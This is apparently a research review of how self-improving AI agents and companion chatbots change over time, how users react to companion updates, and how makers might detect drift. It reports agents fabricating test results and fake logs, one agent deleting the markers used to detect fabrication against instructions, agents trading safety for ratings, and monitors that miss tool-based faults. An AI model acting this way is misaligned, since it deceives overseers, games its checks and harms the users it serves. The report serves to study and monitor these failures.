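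These histories were hand-written, so the cases show how models use a biased record but not whether an agent would produce one itself. The researchers therefore had a service agent build its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. If this result holds more widely, an agent's behaviour could change sharply after one customer's reaction, and a long period without trouble would be weak evidence that its memory was harmless.

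Memory may also make models more likely to fabricate results. In 30 tasks that required a broken tool, two models each fabricated a result in three more cases when they had access to about 1,300 plans from earlier tasks. An increase this small could easily be chance.

### When an agent builds tools or changes its workflow

Some agents write small programs during a task and save them as tools to reuse. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive of files. The second was similar but carried a hidden risk, such as an archive built to overwrite a sensitive system file. On average, the agents handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the saved tool was flawed, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool but left out a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and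 phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Agents were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.28% of the samples. GPT-4o refused 0.27%, or one sample.

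To test changes in workflow, Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that performs best. After 20 rounds of search on coding problems, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. But refusals of requests for malicious software fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow looked harmless, since it only made three independent attempts at each problem and then chose one, but the selection step tended to favour more detailed solutions. It chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message saying it had.

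The Darwin Gödel Machine, from Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), goes further by letting a coding agent rewrite its own program. It keeps an archive of agents, picks one, has it propose and make a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming problems. Variants that still work join the archive and can be changed further. The underlying language model does not change. The system's score on a standard set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%.

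Some of the machine's agents also learned to cheat. They claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not, and wrote fake logs of passed tests, which later steps relied on. When the researchers set the machine to reduce these fabrications, they detected them using markers that the program added to its logs whenever an agent really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to. The researchers discovered this because the archive kept every version of the code. A self-improving system that can edit how it is measured can raise its score without fixing the fault.

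### Causes and repairs

Shao and colleagues suggest three causes that the routes may share. Safety training may be too shallow to survive later changes. Agents may rely too much on outside code and their own past experience. Repeated feedback may strengthen a tendency to put pursuing the goal and pleasing the user ahead of other limits. The study does not test these hypotheses separately.

The researchers tried a simple repair for most of the problems. For the self-trained model, they added safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers, which taught it to prefer the safer answer in each. For memory, they told the model that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself. For workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe solutions.

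| What the test measured | Before | After self-improvement | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, self-trained 7-billion-parameter base model | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Refusals of malicious software, agent with memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Unsafe responses in the 40 memory cases, average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Refusals of malicious software, optimised workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

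None of the repairs restored safety to its starting level. Safety training came closest, recovering nearly three-quarters of a small loss, but it required outside data and human supervision, which Absolute Zero was designed to do without. The memory instruction was easy to add, and the coding agent still solved 60% of a set of real software problems with it. The workflow instruction helped least. It also has to go in the right place, which nobody can know until the search has produced a workflow and someone has found its weak point.

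A prompt worked much better against malicious code from outside. When the researchers told models to assess a project's safety before packaging it, refusals rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models could evidently detect many of the threats but did not check for them unless prompted. They still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects, and the figures do not measure how often the same prompt would make them reject harmless ones. For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool and checking it again before reuse, but did not test this.

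### Do newer models do better?

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests with 11 models, most of them newer. This is not an independent replication, because the report comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also led the first study, and the two teams overlap.

Most of the newer models did no better. With biased memories, ten of the 11 gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of the service cases and at least half of the medical ones. GPT-5.2 failed every service case with these memories but none without memory. The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed all 40 cases with and without memory. The sales results are harder to interpret because the other ten models failed 40% to 80% of those cases even without memory.

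The instruction to treat memories with caution had little effect. Across all 11 models, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 89% to 80% in the service cases and from 64% to 55% in the medical ones. The instruction eliminated GPT-5.2's failures in sales but did not reduce its failures in customer service. Two other models did worse in sales with the instruction, though the difference was only two cases out of ten.

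The results for tools varied more between models. A safety reminder cut the share of malicious projects that the agents accepted from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 95% to under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but the share stayed at 89% for Seed-OSS-36B, a smaller model from ByteDance. The reminder was less reliable for tools that the agents had made themselves. Claude still misused 40% of them, and Kimi K2's rate rose from 40% to 52%.

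In another experiment, self-modification seemed to make agents safer. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read and post on Moltbook for 48 hours and edit their own persona files. Some models edited the files often and others rarely did, and agents that started with a strongly security-minded file tended to leave it alone. The researchers then gave one edited file to four models and tested them with 30 attacks that used hidden instructions or fake websites. All four resisted the attacks at least as well as before, and the attacks' success rate against the weakest model fell from 53% to 33%.

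The likely explanation is what the agents had been reading. One agent counted 34 posts about safety awareness among Moltbook's 100 most popular. After two days of reading warnings about scams, agents may well write themselves more suspicious instructions. The experiment tested only one edited file against one kind of attack, but it shows that the direction in which an agent changes itself depends on what it learns from, which for a companion is mostly conversation with one person.

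### How SEABench traces a failure to self-improvement

A fall in the average safety score does not show why a particular failure happened. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent might have failed the same task without any stored changes. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) tried to distinguish failures caused by stored changes from those caused by this variation.

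Their benchmark is a simulated personal assistant with access to the emails, calendar, health records, finances and contacts of a fictional woman, Alice. It has 48 sequences of ten tasks. During the first five tasks of each sequence, the agent gets feedback on whether it completed the work. It may store changes in one of three places: its instruction files, its memory or its tools. Its weights do not change. The researchers then block further changes and give it five safety tests, each of which it can complete without doing anything unsafe. It never receives its safety scores, so it cannot learn from them how to pass.

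A second agent, identical at the start but unable to store changes, takes the same safety tests. A failure counts as a result of self-improvement only if the self-improving agent behaves unsafely, the second agent behaves safely, and an AI judge gives at least 4 out of 5 for how clearly the failure can be traced to something the self-improving agent stored. With three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna), 316 of 720 tests produced such a failure. The self-improving agents also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% against 35.7%.

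The way the researchers chose the tests makes it misleading that the unchanging agents failed none of the 720. They began with tests that the unchanging agent had passed, then had a program rewrite each one up to five times, looking for a version that the self-improving agent would fail and the unchanging one would pass. Because they were searching for failures, 316 out of 720 is not an estimate of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

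Counting every version that the program tried gives a fairer comparison. The self-improving agents behaved unsafely in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanging ones in 833 (24%). Only the self-improving agent failed in 514 attempts, and only the unchanging one failed in 242. Self-improvement therefore made failure more common overall, but it seems to have prevented some failures. Even these figures come from a search that favoured tests the self-improving agent would fail.

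The stored changes show how the failures arise. One agent, after doing paperwork on Alice's benefits, wrote a permanent rule to include complete insurance numbers in all such work. Alice later asked it to send a friend a casual message saying that she might be late for dinner, and explicitly asked it to include her insurance and bank account numbers. Its reply included them, while a copy of the agent that did not change itself kept to the safety limit. Another agent, after failing a task, stored an instruction to reconstruct missing information confidently and leave out any note that evidence was lacking. It later produced five commitments from a workshop that had no minutes, and marked the summary as ready to use.

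The twin shows what would have happened without any self-improvement, but it cannot identify which stored change caused the difference. Das and colleagues would need an agent that differed from the self-improving one by a single entry to identify it. They acknowledge this limitation, and the attribution to a specific note is based on the AI judge's opinion.

The researchers also tested a safeguard that checks the model's written reasoning before its reply is sent. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures caused by instruction files or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Many commercial models do not reveal their full reasoning, so an outside company often could not use this method.

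### How much of this applies to companions?

None of these experiments used a companion product. The medical and service cases are the closest match, because a companion that stored its replies with the user's reactions would have the same kind of record. Suppose Dana's companion has recorded that she responds with a heart when it soothes her and a thumbs-down when it gives practical advice. If she mentions that her chest has hurt since lunch, the record favours soothing her. Most of the current models that Liu and colleagues tested handled this kind of conflict badly in the medical cases.

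The cases probably exaggerate how strongly memory would influence a companion. They give the model a short, one-sided history and a clear idea of success, whereas a companion's notes would be vaguer and mixed with years of other material. A good persona file might also say that Dana's health comes before her approval. But the models did worst when nothing looked like an emergency, and most harm from a flattering companion would come through messages that look routine, such as those about Dana's sister.

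The other routes apply less directly to companions. A companion cannot train itself as Absolute Zero does, because no program can check whether a reply was a good thing to say to a friend. But the finding that harmless training data can weaken refusals is relevant to any maker that fine-tunes a model to be warmer or more in character. The workflow result has a parallel in Chai's app, which chooses among drafts and will send an unsafe one if it is the most engaging. Self-made tools matter less for now because most companions mainly talk, but they would matter more if a companion could send messages or handle records for its user, as Alice's assistant does.

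Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that a model can have a biased memory without behaving unsafely as a result. A companion maker could reduce the risk by testing several models with realistic memories before choosing one. A maker that rents its model would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model.

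## What does an unexpected change do to the people who use a companion?

People who use an AI companion notice a change when it starts to talk differently, since they can't see its weights and may never read its persona file. Some react as if they had lost a partner. Most of the evidence concerns changes that companies made on purpose, because a deliberate update has a date and researchers can compare what users wrote before and after it.

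### Two updates that users mourned

In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play from its companions worldwide, after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject". Users did not know why the companions had changed or how long the change would last. Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines.

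In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, a release it had advertised in advance. The new model was reportedly less sycophantic but also colder, and many users had liked the old model's warmth.

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared the two cases in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*. A language model labelled the posts for sentiment, emotion and mentions of loss or mental health. Two of the researchers checked 350 posts by hand, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026).

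| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Negative posts on the Replika forum were above their earlier level on 29 of the 30 days after the change. Replika's users mostly expressed sadness, while ChatGPT's were more often angry, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*. Advance notice might explain the milder reaction to GPT-5, but the two products also attract different users. The researchers also surveyed 1,452 people and found that Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, a video-game character, a car or a brand.

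People who post on Reddit are self-selected and probably use these products more than most. De Freitas expects average users to react in the same direction but less strongly. Words such as "depressed" are only language markers, not diagnoses. Both companies chose their updates, so the study shows how people respond to a sudden change but not to drift.

### Which changes hurt most?

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 changes that companies made to companions between February 2023 and May 2026, from shutdowns to shorter chat histories. For 19 of them, they could measure the reaction on Reddit, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after each change. Classifiers estimated how many contained language typical of anxiety, stress, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The statistical model was, in outline,

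expected level = usual level + existing trend + background + jump + (change in trend × days since)

The background term comes from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, so it should reflect events that affected everybody. The jump is the immediate effect of the change. On average, the odds of anxious language rose by 10.1% and those of suicidal language by 11.5%. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2% would afterwards. Plausible values for the change in the odds of suicidal language range from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 25%.

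The jump was larger when a change removed something the relationship depended on, such as a particular model or the ability to talk romantically. In those cases, the odds of suicidal language rose by 46% more than in other cases. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no practical help, such as exported chats or temporary access to the old version. Companies offered such help in eight of the 30 cases. Several of these reactions eased over the following two weeks.

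Do and colleagues judge a change by what users lose, so they rated the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as low in "relational discontinuity" because users kept the same model and features. Slow drift would also get a low rating. Their list includes a change only if users lost access to a companion altogether or there was a documented negative reaction. If a companion gradually became more flattering and its users enjoyed it, the change would not be listed.

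### Changes without an announcement

There is less evidence on drift itself. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, found reports of continuing personality drift within the same model version in about 22% of discussions about models. These users were constantly unsure whether their companion would stay the same. Their reports aren't enough to tell drift from an unannounced update, or from a user paying closer attention.

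A companion can also upset its user with no sign of an update. Sónia Veenstra, a former clinical psychologist in Lisbon, was in a two-year relationship with Steve, a Nomi companion. According to Antena 3's *„Tremuram, plângeam, respiram greu”*, which retells a Guardian article, Steve made advances to another AI character in a group chat, although Veenstra believed they had agreed to be monogamous. Steve apologised repeatedly, but she could not get past it. She described crying and feeling disoriented. The other character may have influenced Steve's replies, since models in conversation tend to pick up each other's style, but nobody has tested that explanation.

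### Short relief and later trouble

Forum posts seldom show how one person's mood changes from day to day. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who used role-play companions, then followed 102 others for two weeks. For the second study, they built an app modelled on Character.AI, with popular characters and a memory that lasted between sessions.

The study used ecological momentary assessment, in which people answer brief questions many times during everyday life instead of recalling their feelings later. For seven days, participants chatted with a character and chose an emoji for their mood three times a day: when they first logged in, after five minutes of chatting and after another five. For the next seven days they did not chat. They also completed a standard eight-question depression scale at the start, on day 7 and on day 14.

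The researchers grouped participants by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Fifty-seven had low scores on all three, and the other 45 fell into three more vulnerable groups. Mood tended to improve during a day's chatting in every group, but the improvement was not statistically reliable in the group whose main problem was anxiety, and that group's mood declined over most of the week. In the other two vulnerable groups, depression scores fell during the week of chatting. The one with mild distress then got worse again in the second week, and several of its members approached or passed the usual threshold for moderate depression. Measuring only the sessions, or only the first week, would have led the researchers to record a benefit.

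This relapse is weak evidence, because the group had ten people and the reported statistics do not fit together. A test value of 1.05 would normally give a p-value of about 0.29, which is not significant, but the paper reports 0.040. Deng and colleagues also describe no comparison group that went without a companion throughout. Even if the relapse is real, chatting may have done harm that was hidden by the relief it brought, or people may have felt worse because the study took the companion away. In the second case, the participants experienced a smaller version of what happened to Replika's users.

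Longer studies also find both comfort and distress. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users. Researchers compared their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. The later posts were more about relationships, but also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also compared them with similar users, because people may turn to a companion when their lives are already getting worse.

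Deng and colleagues also ran 17,305 exchanges through an automatic filter for risky content and checked what it flagged. The healthy group had the highest share, 24%, compared with 6% to 12% in the vulnerable groups, so safeguards that count flagged messages would concentrate on the people who seemed to be coping best. Most of the risky content was violence or harassment, including gory battle scenes with fictional villains. Its timing was less predictable among vulnerable users. In the anxious group, the stretch between the first and last flagged exchange covered more than 60% of the conversation on one day and about 5% on another. In the healthy group, it usually stayed between 40% and 50%. Some of this irregularity may be due to chance, because the vulnerable groups had only 10 to 23 people each, while the healthy group had 57, and averages from smaller groups vary more.

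### How user and companion change each other

Deng and colleagues interviewed one user who had started using a companion to vent. The character had a harsh persona and answered with hostility, which made the user angrier, and the exchange escalated. The user said the character stayed "in my head" afterwards and made them more likely to be blunt with people who had crossed a line. Another user felt comforted while chatting, then realised they would rather talk to the companion than to people, and felt bad about it.

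Deng and colleagues call this a feedback loop between user and system. A simple model shows why neither side can explain it alone. Let *d* be Dana's distance from her family and *s* her companion's tendency to take her side. Suppose that they change each week as follows:

d′ = 0.8d + 0.3s

s′ = 0.8s + 0.3d

Without the other's influence, each would shrink by a fifth every week. With it, if both start at 1, both reach 1.1 after a week and about 2.6 after ten weeks. If Dana stopped listening or the companion stopped adapting, both would eventually fade. The numbers are invented, but they show how testing the companion with a scripted user could miss the problem, since a scripted user does not grow more distant from anybody. The loop can also be helpful. If the companion encouraged Dana to call her sister and the call went well, the same feedback would bring her closer to her family.

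*Beyond Her* has better evidence for the user's half of the loop than for the companion's, because it did not track how stored memories changed the characters. An account from China covers both halves, though less rigorously. In November 2025, a woman surnamed Chen used Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot app, to create a companion based on her former boyfriend, with details of his personality and recordings of his voice. She told Sixth Tone, in *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), that it gradually became less like him because it was more attentive and always available. She came to value it more than her memories of her time with him. She and the companion exchanged more than 35,000 messages, which made her cling to the past when she had hoped to move on. Chen did not experience the companion's change as a loss, so it would not have shown up as a rise in negative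 posts.

### Why correcting a companion can also hurt

Suppose the company that makes Dana's companion discovers that the companion has been taking her side for a year. If the company does nothing, she may lose touch with her sister. If it restores the candid character, the companion will suddenly start questioning her account of every quarrel, which may feel to her like rejection by someone who used to understand her.

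Real corrections have had this effect. Safety or regulation was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied. After a 14-year-old user's suicide, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chat. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes the ban as a much-needed step, but several users called it "absolute hell".

Correcting a companion's behaviour is probably more painful for users the longer they have had to get used to it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days, before most people could have built a relationship around it. By August, some users had been used to GPT-4o's ordinary warmth for more than a year. De Freitas advises companies to minimise updates that change a model's warmth, but this advice is hard to follow when the warmth has become part of what needs correcting.

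Users also want characters to surprise them and to remain themselves, and these wishes conflict. When Character.AI introduced a new model, users complained that its characters had become repetitive and no longer matched their earlier personalities. De Freitas and colleagues' 2024 paper offers a possible way to reconcile these wishes. Earlier psychological research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by moral traits and personality than by memories. Users might therefore accept a companion that keeps learning about them if its values and manner stay the same. But a maker can't completely separate what a companion learns from its values and manner, as the note about Dana's sister showed.

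Who makes the change may also matter. Tribuna do Paraná's *Usuários de IA criam laços emocionais e temem perder companheiros "imaginários"* describes research from the universities of Surrey and Cardiff in which users who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable. The researchers recommend consulting users before changing an app.

Copying a companion does not necessarily preserve it. On 15 July 2026, the day new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen dropped their custom companions. Li, a 24-year-old postgraduate in Kunming, lost Scaramouche, a video game character she had talked to for two years, at one time for more than five hours a day. She credited it with pulling her out of self-doubt. She understood the business and regulatory reasons, but felt that the blunt shutdown disregarded what users had invested. Doubao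 gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app. Another user, Chen, moved hers and also paid for a new version on another platform, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same.

Users of GPT-4o had a similar experience. OpenAI restored the model after protests in August 2025, then withdrew it in February 2026. The company said it had built the old model's warmth into newer ones, but Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* found people still mourning the old model because the new ones communicated differently. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*.

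In March 2023, Replika offered the old version of their companion to everyone who had joined before February, and De Freitas and colleagues predicted that such an offer would reduce the sense of loss. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts from five Reddit communities and found that people who believed a change was reversible could get trapped in repeated attempts to fix their companion. People who ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure. Replika's advice to keep chatting until a companion feels like itself again could encourage those repeated attempts. A maker that corrects a companion should therefore tell users plainly whether the old character can come back, so that they don't spend months trying to recover one that no longer exists.

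## How can anyone tell that a companion has changed?

User complaints are a poor guide to whether a companion has changed, because few people object when it becomes more agreeable. A maker can detect changes more dependably by recording the companion's replies to a set of prompts, repeating the prompts later and scoring both sets of replies. The maker then works out whether the scores differ by more than chance would produce, and which part of the system caused the difference.

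### Recording a baseline

The baseline consists of saved copies of the companion's parts and its replies to a set of probes, which are fixed questions or scripted conversations. For Dana's companion, one probe might be "Was I unfair to my sister?" and another might be a ten-message account of a quarrel. The maker should run each probe many times, because a model's replies vary even when it has not changed.

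The maker should send the probes to a copy of the companion, as in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. If the maker questioned the live companion, the app might store the questions as memories, and the testing itself would cause drift.

Some answers should change. If Dana gets a new job, the companion should name the new one when asked. But its candour and its limits should stay the same, so most of the probes should test those. The maker also has to anticipate which faults to test for, which OpenAI did not do when it released its flattering GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

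Drift also depends on the type of conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) compares long dialogues about a model's assigned character with long ones in which the user wants help with a task. The models' knowledge of the character, use of its style and consistency in playing it all declined over time, more steeply in the task dialogues. A maker that only asked its companion about itself could therefore underestimate the drift. But excessive caution grew only in the dialogues about the character, so a maker needs to test both kinds.

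A fixed script makes two versions of a companion easy to compare, but real users react to what a companion tells them. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulated user who reacts too. Over 20 turns, this user holds back a list of private matters and brings up each one only after the companion meets a condition set for it. A companion that offers only quick reassurance may never hear the deeper ones. This is more realistic than a fixed script, but two versions will have different conversations, which makes a difference in their scores harder to interpret.

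### Measuring distance from the baseline

The cheapest way to score a reply is to measure how far its meaning has moved. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, ask a simulated character the same probe questions before a conversation and at intervals during it. If A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t and E is the embedding, then

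drift = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If each embedding had only two numbers, and the two answers had the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine would be (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, so the drift would be 1 − 0.96 = 0.04.

Luo and Laban used the measure to test a way of making characters more stable. They gave 50 characters three conversations each, of up to 20 messages, and probed their concerns, emotions and motivations. In one condition, the character's model read an ordinary transcript with role labels. In the other, the software relabelled each message from the character's point of view, as coming from "self" or "partner". Relabelling reduced drift with all three models they tried. The largest improvement, three-quarters of a standard deviation, was in the emotions reported by characters running on GPT-4o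 mini. These characters were people seeking advice, so the measure would need checking before a maker relied on it for a companion.

Distance shows how much an answer has changed but not whether the change matters. "You were unfair to your sister" and "You weren't unfair to your sister" share a subject and most of their words, so an embedding model may place them close together. Starting to use a new pet name could produce a larger distance than ceasing to give an honest opinion. Luo and Laban also turned off the random element in the models' replies for this test, which a commercial product probably wouldn't do. If a companion's baseline answers to one question are already 0.10 apart on average, a later distance of 0.12 is weak evidence that it has changed.

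### Scoring by people and by other models

To find out whether a change is for the worse, a person or another model has to read the replies. AI judges are cheaper, and makers can design them to give verdicts that are easier to check. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes instructions for an AI judge to compare each new line with everything the same speaker has said before. The judge must give a one-sentence reason and list the numbers of any lines that clearly conflict, so staff can look them up.

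Judges often disagree, and raw agreement can make them look more reliable than they are. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), two people judged whether failures of memory systems counted as drift. They agreed 83.3% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 71% of the time by chance, because one answer was much more common than the other.

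Drift seems especially hard to judge one message at a time. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, originally had raters label each of a model's messages as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and as fit to send or not. The raters agreed little more than they would have by chance (kappa was between 0.03 and 0.05), so the researchers withdrew the measure. If a companion gradually becomes more flattering, the change may be just as hard to see in a single message, since each reply can be reasonable on its own.

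Finer rating scales don't necessarily help. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of real companion conversations, found that its AI judge agreed with people more closely on yes-or-no verdicts about replies (kappa 0.804) than on a graded scale (0.545). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tried a judge that scored replies from 1 to 7. The judge agreed with a simpler classifier but added little detail, because scores were already at their maximum. When the model reasoned before answering, both the judge and the classifier missed a drift that did not show in its final replies.

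Judges also differ in how strict they are. *CompanionBench* uses judges from several model families and corrects their scales with item response theory, a method from exam scoring that can distinguish a harsh marker from a weak answer. If a supplier updates the judging model between January and June, the companion's scores may change even if the companion has not. The maker should therefore have the June judge rescore the January replies.

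The choice of what to count can hide a problem in another way. When Fraile Navarro's agent Paul lost its persona, the most extreme failures were replies consisting of a bare token. Fraile Navarro found that these fell from five sessions in ten to none as the number of automated messages rose from one to 15. But the agent dissociated itself from Paul about as often overall, so a monitor that counted only the bare replies would have recorded a steady improvement.

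A model can revise its self-description without behaving differently, as the MICROVERSE agents showed, so a personality questionnaire is quick to score but not enough to tell whether a companion's behaviour has changed. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) describes a way to compare self-description with behaviour, designed for simulated users. The model first rates itself on six traits, with the questions shuffled and repeated to reduce noise. It then chooses what to do in 30 situations, where each option has a preset score, and writes free answers to 18 prompts, which an AI judge scores three times each. The researchers measure how well each set of scores correlates with the self-ratings. If both sets match the self-ratings, the question format is unlikely to explain the match. If a companion rated itself as candid but kept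 choosing the flattering option, its choices would be the better guide to how it will treat Dana.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Some changes may be visible inside the model before anyone notices them in its replies. Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure traits such as sycophancy in this way. To build one, they have a model answer the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it, then compare its activations:

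v = (mean activations when showing the trait) − (mean activations when not showing it)

Projecting the activations from a later reply onto a trait's persona vector, v, gives a score for that trait. The Assistant Axis is built in a similar way, but persona vectors would let a maker track only a romantic character's sycophancy and ignore its warmth. If the baseline replies averaged 2.0 on the sycophancy vector with a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of 3.5 a month later would be worth investigating.

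The comparison has to allow for the topic of conversation. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* examines how models' activations shift towards the personality of the person they are talking to. Even with neutral users, the topic accounted for 53% to 64% of the variation in the models' measured traits, with creative writing and politics at opposite ends of a scale from agreeable to antagonistic. If Dana started talking about an election, her companion's scores could shift a lot without any lasting change in the companion. Fixed probes avoid this problem, but a monitor that runs on live conversations would have to compare conversations on similar topics.

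The researchers found shifts in the activations, and text features and a separate AI judge supported this finding. The researchers suggest using internal monitoring alongside tests of behaviour, which is sensible because a vector covers only the trait it was built for. However, a company that rents its model usually can't see the activations.

### Is the difference larger than chance?

Any two batches of replies will differ somewhat, so the maker needs to know how much they differ when nothing has changed. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) calls this the noise floor. The study measures how stored memories alter a model's reasoning by lining up the steps of two pieces of reasoning and calculating how far apart they are. To check the method, the researchers also made changes whose effects they could predict. They expected rewording a prompt without changing its content to have almost no effect, and telling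 the model about a major life event to have a large one.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the meaningless changes raised the distance 11.3% above the noise floor, which was not statistically significant, and the life events raised it 77.8% above. With Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 2.0% and 23.2%. Because the same kind of life event produced such different readings, a maker that changed models would have to set a new alarm threshold.

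Harmful replies are harder to monitor because they are rare. Suppose 1% of a companion's conversations contain one, and the maker wants to know whether a new version has doubled the rate to 2%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling (the power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of conversations needed with each version is roughly

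n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With the rates filled in,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

An expert who talked to each version 50 times would probably see at most one or two harmful replies from either. The formula also assumes that the conversations are independent, so a maker who asked one question 2,300 times would learn mostly about that question.

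Frequent checking also raises the risk of false alarms. If the maker tests an unchanged companion every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. Dividing the daily level by 30 brings the monthly risk down to about 5%, but each test then needs about 4,700 conversations per version to keep its 80% power.

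### When only a few companions change

These calculations treat the companion as one thing, but each user's copy has its own memory and sometimes its own persona file. Suppose that 1% of users' companions go badly wrong, with harmful replies in half of their conversations, while the rest stay at 1%. The average becomes

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50% = 1.49%

A maker watching the average would need about 8,000 conversations per version to detect this reliably, and might then dismiss it as a small increase. Training could produce such a pattern. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in only 2% of simulated users.

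The problem is easy to detect in an affected companion. The maker could hold ten test conversations with a copy of each companion and flag it if two or more contained something harmful. This would catch about 99% of the affected companions and wrongly flag only 0.4% of the others. With a million users, though, the maker would need to hold ten million conversations. The test would correctly flag about 9,900 companions and wrongly flag about 4,200, and somebody would have to work out which flags were correct.

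That work involves reading private material. A copy of Dana's companion has to include its memories of her, or the test won't cover what makes it hers. Its replies may then mention her quarrels or her health. If the maker uses another company's model to judge the replies, that company receives them too. An automatic system could score them without showing them to staff, but someone would still have to check some of the alarms. The maker could ask for permission first, although people who agree may differ from those who refuse.

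Behnam and colleagues' project illustrates what it takes to study such conversations openly. Ten people consented to the release of 27,218 messages exchanged with an AI companion over periods of 36 to 120 days. The researchers rewrote every message and replaced names and other identifying details. Two of the ten people had sent or received 73% of the messages, so a result pooled across all the messages would mostly describe those two relationships. The researchers therefore also calculated averages in which each person counted equally.

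Their data also show why short probes are a weak test of memory. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% needed anything from outside the current thread, so a maker that picked probes at random would need about 2,900 to get 100 that tested older material. When a message depended on something earlier, the median distance was 2,157 messages. A system that looked only at recent messages found the right message 95.9% of the time overall but 2.2% of the time when it was far back, so a maker that saw only the overall figure could conclude that its companion's memory was working well.

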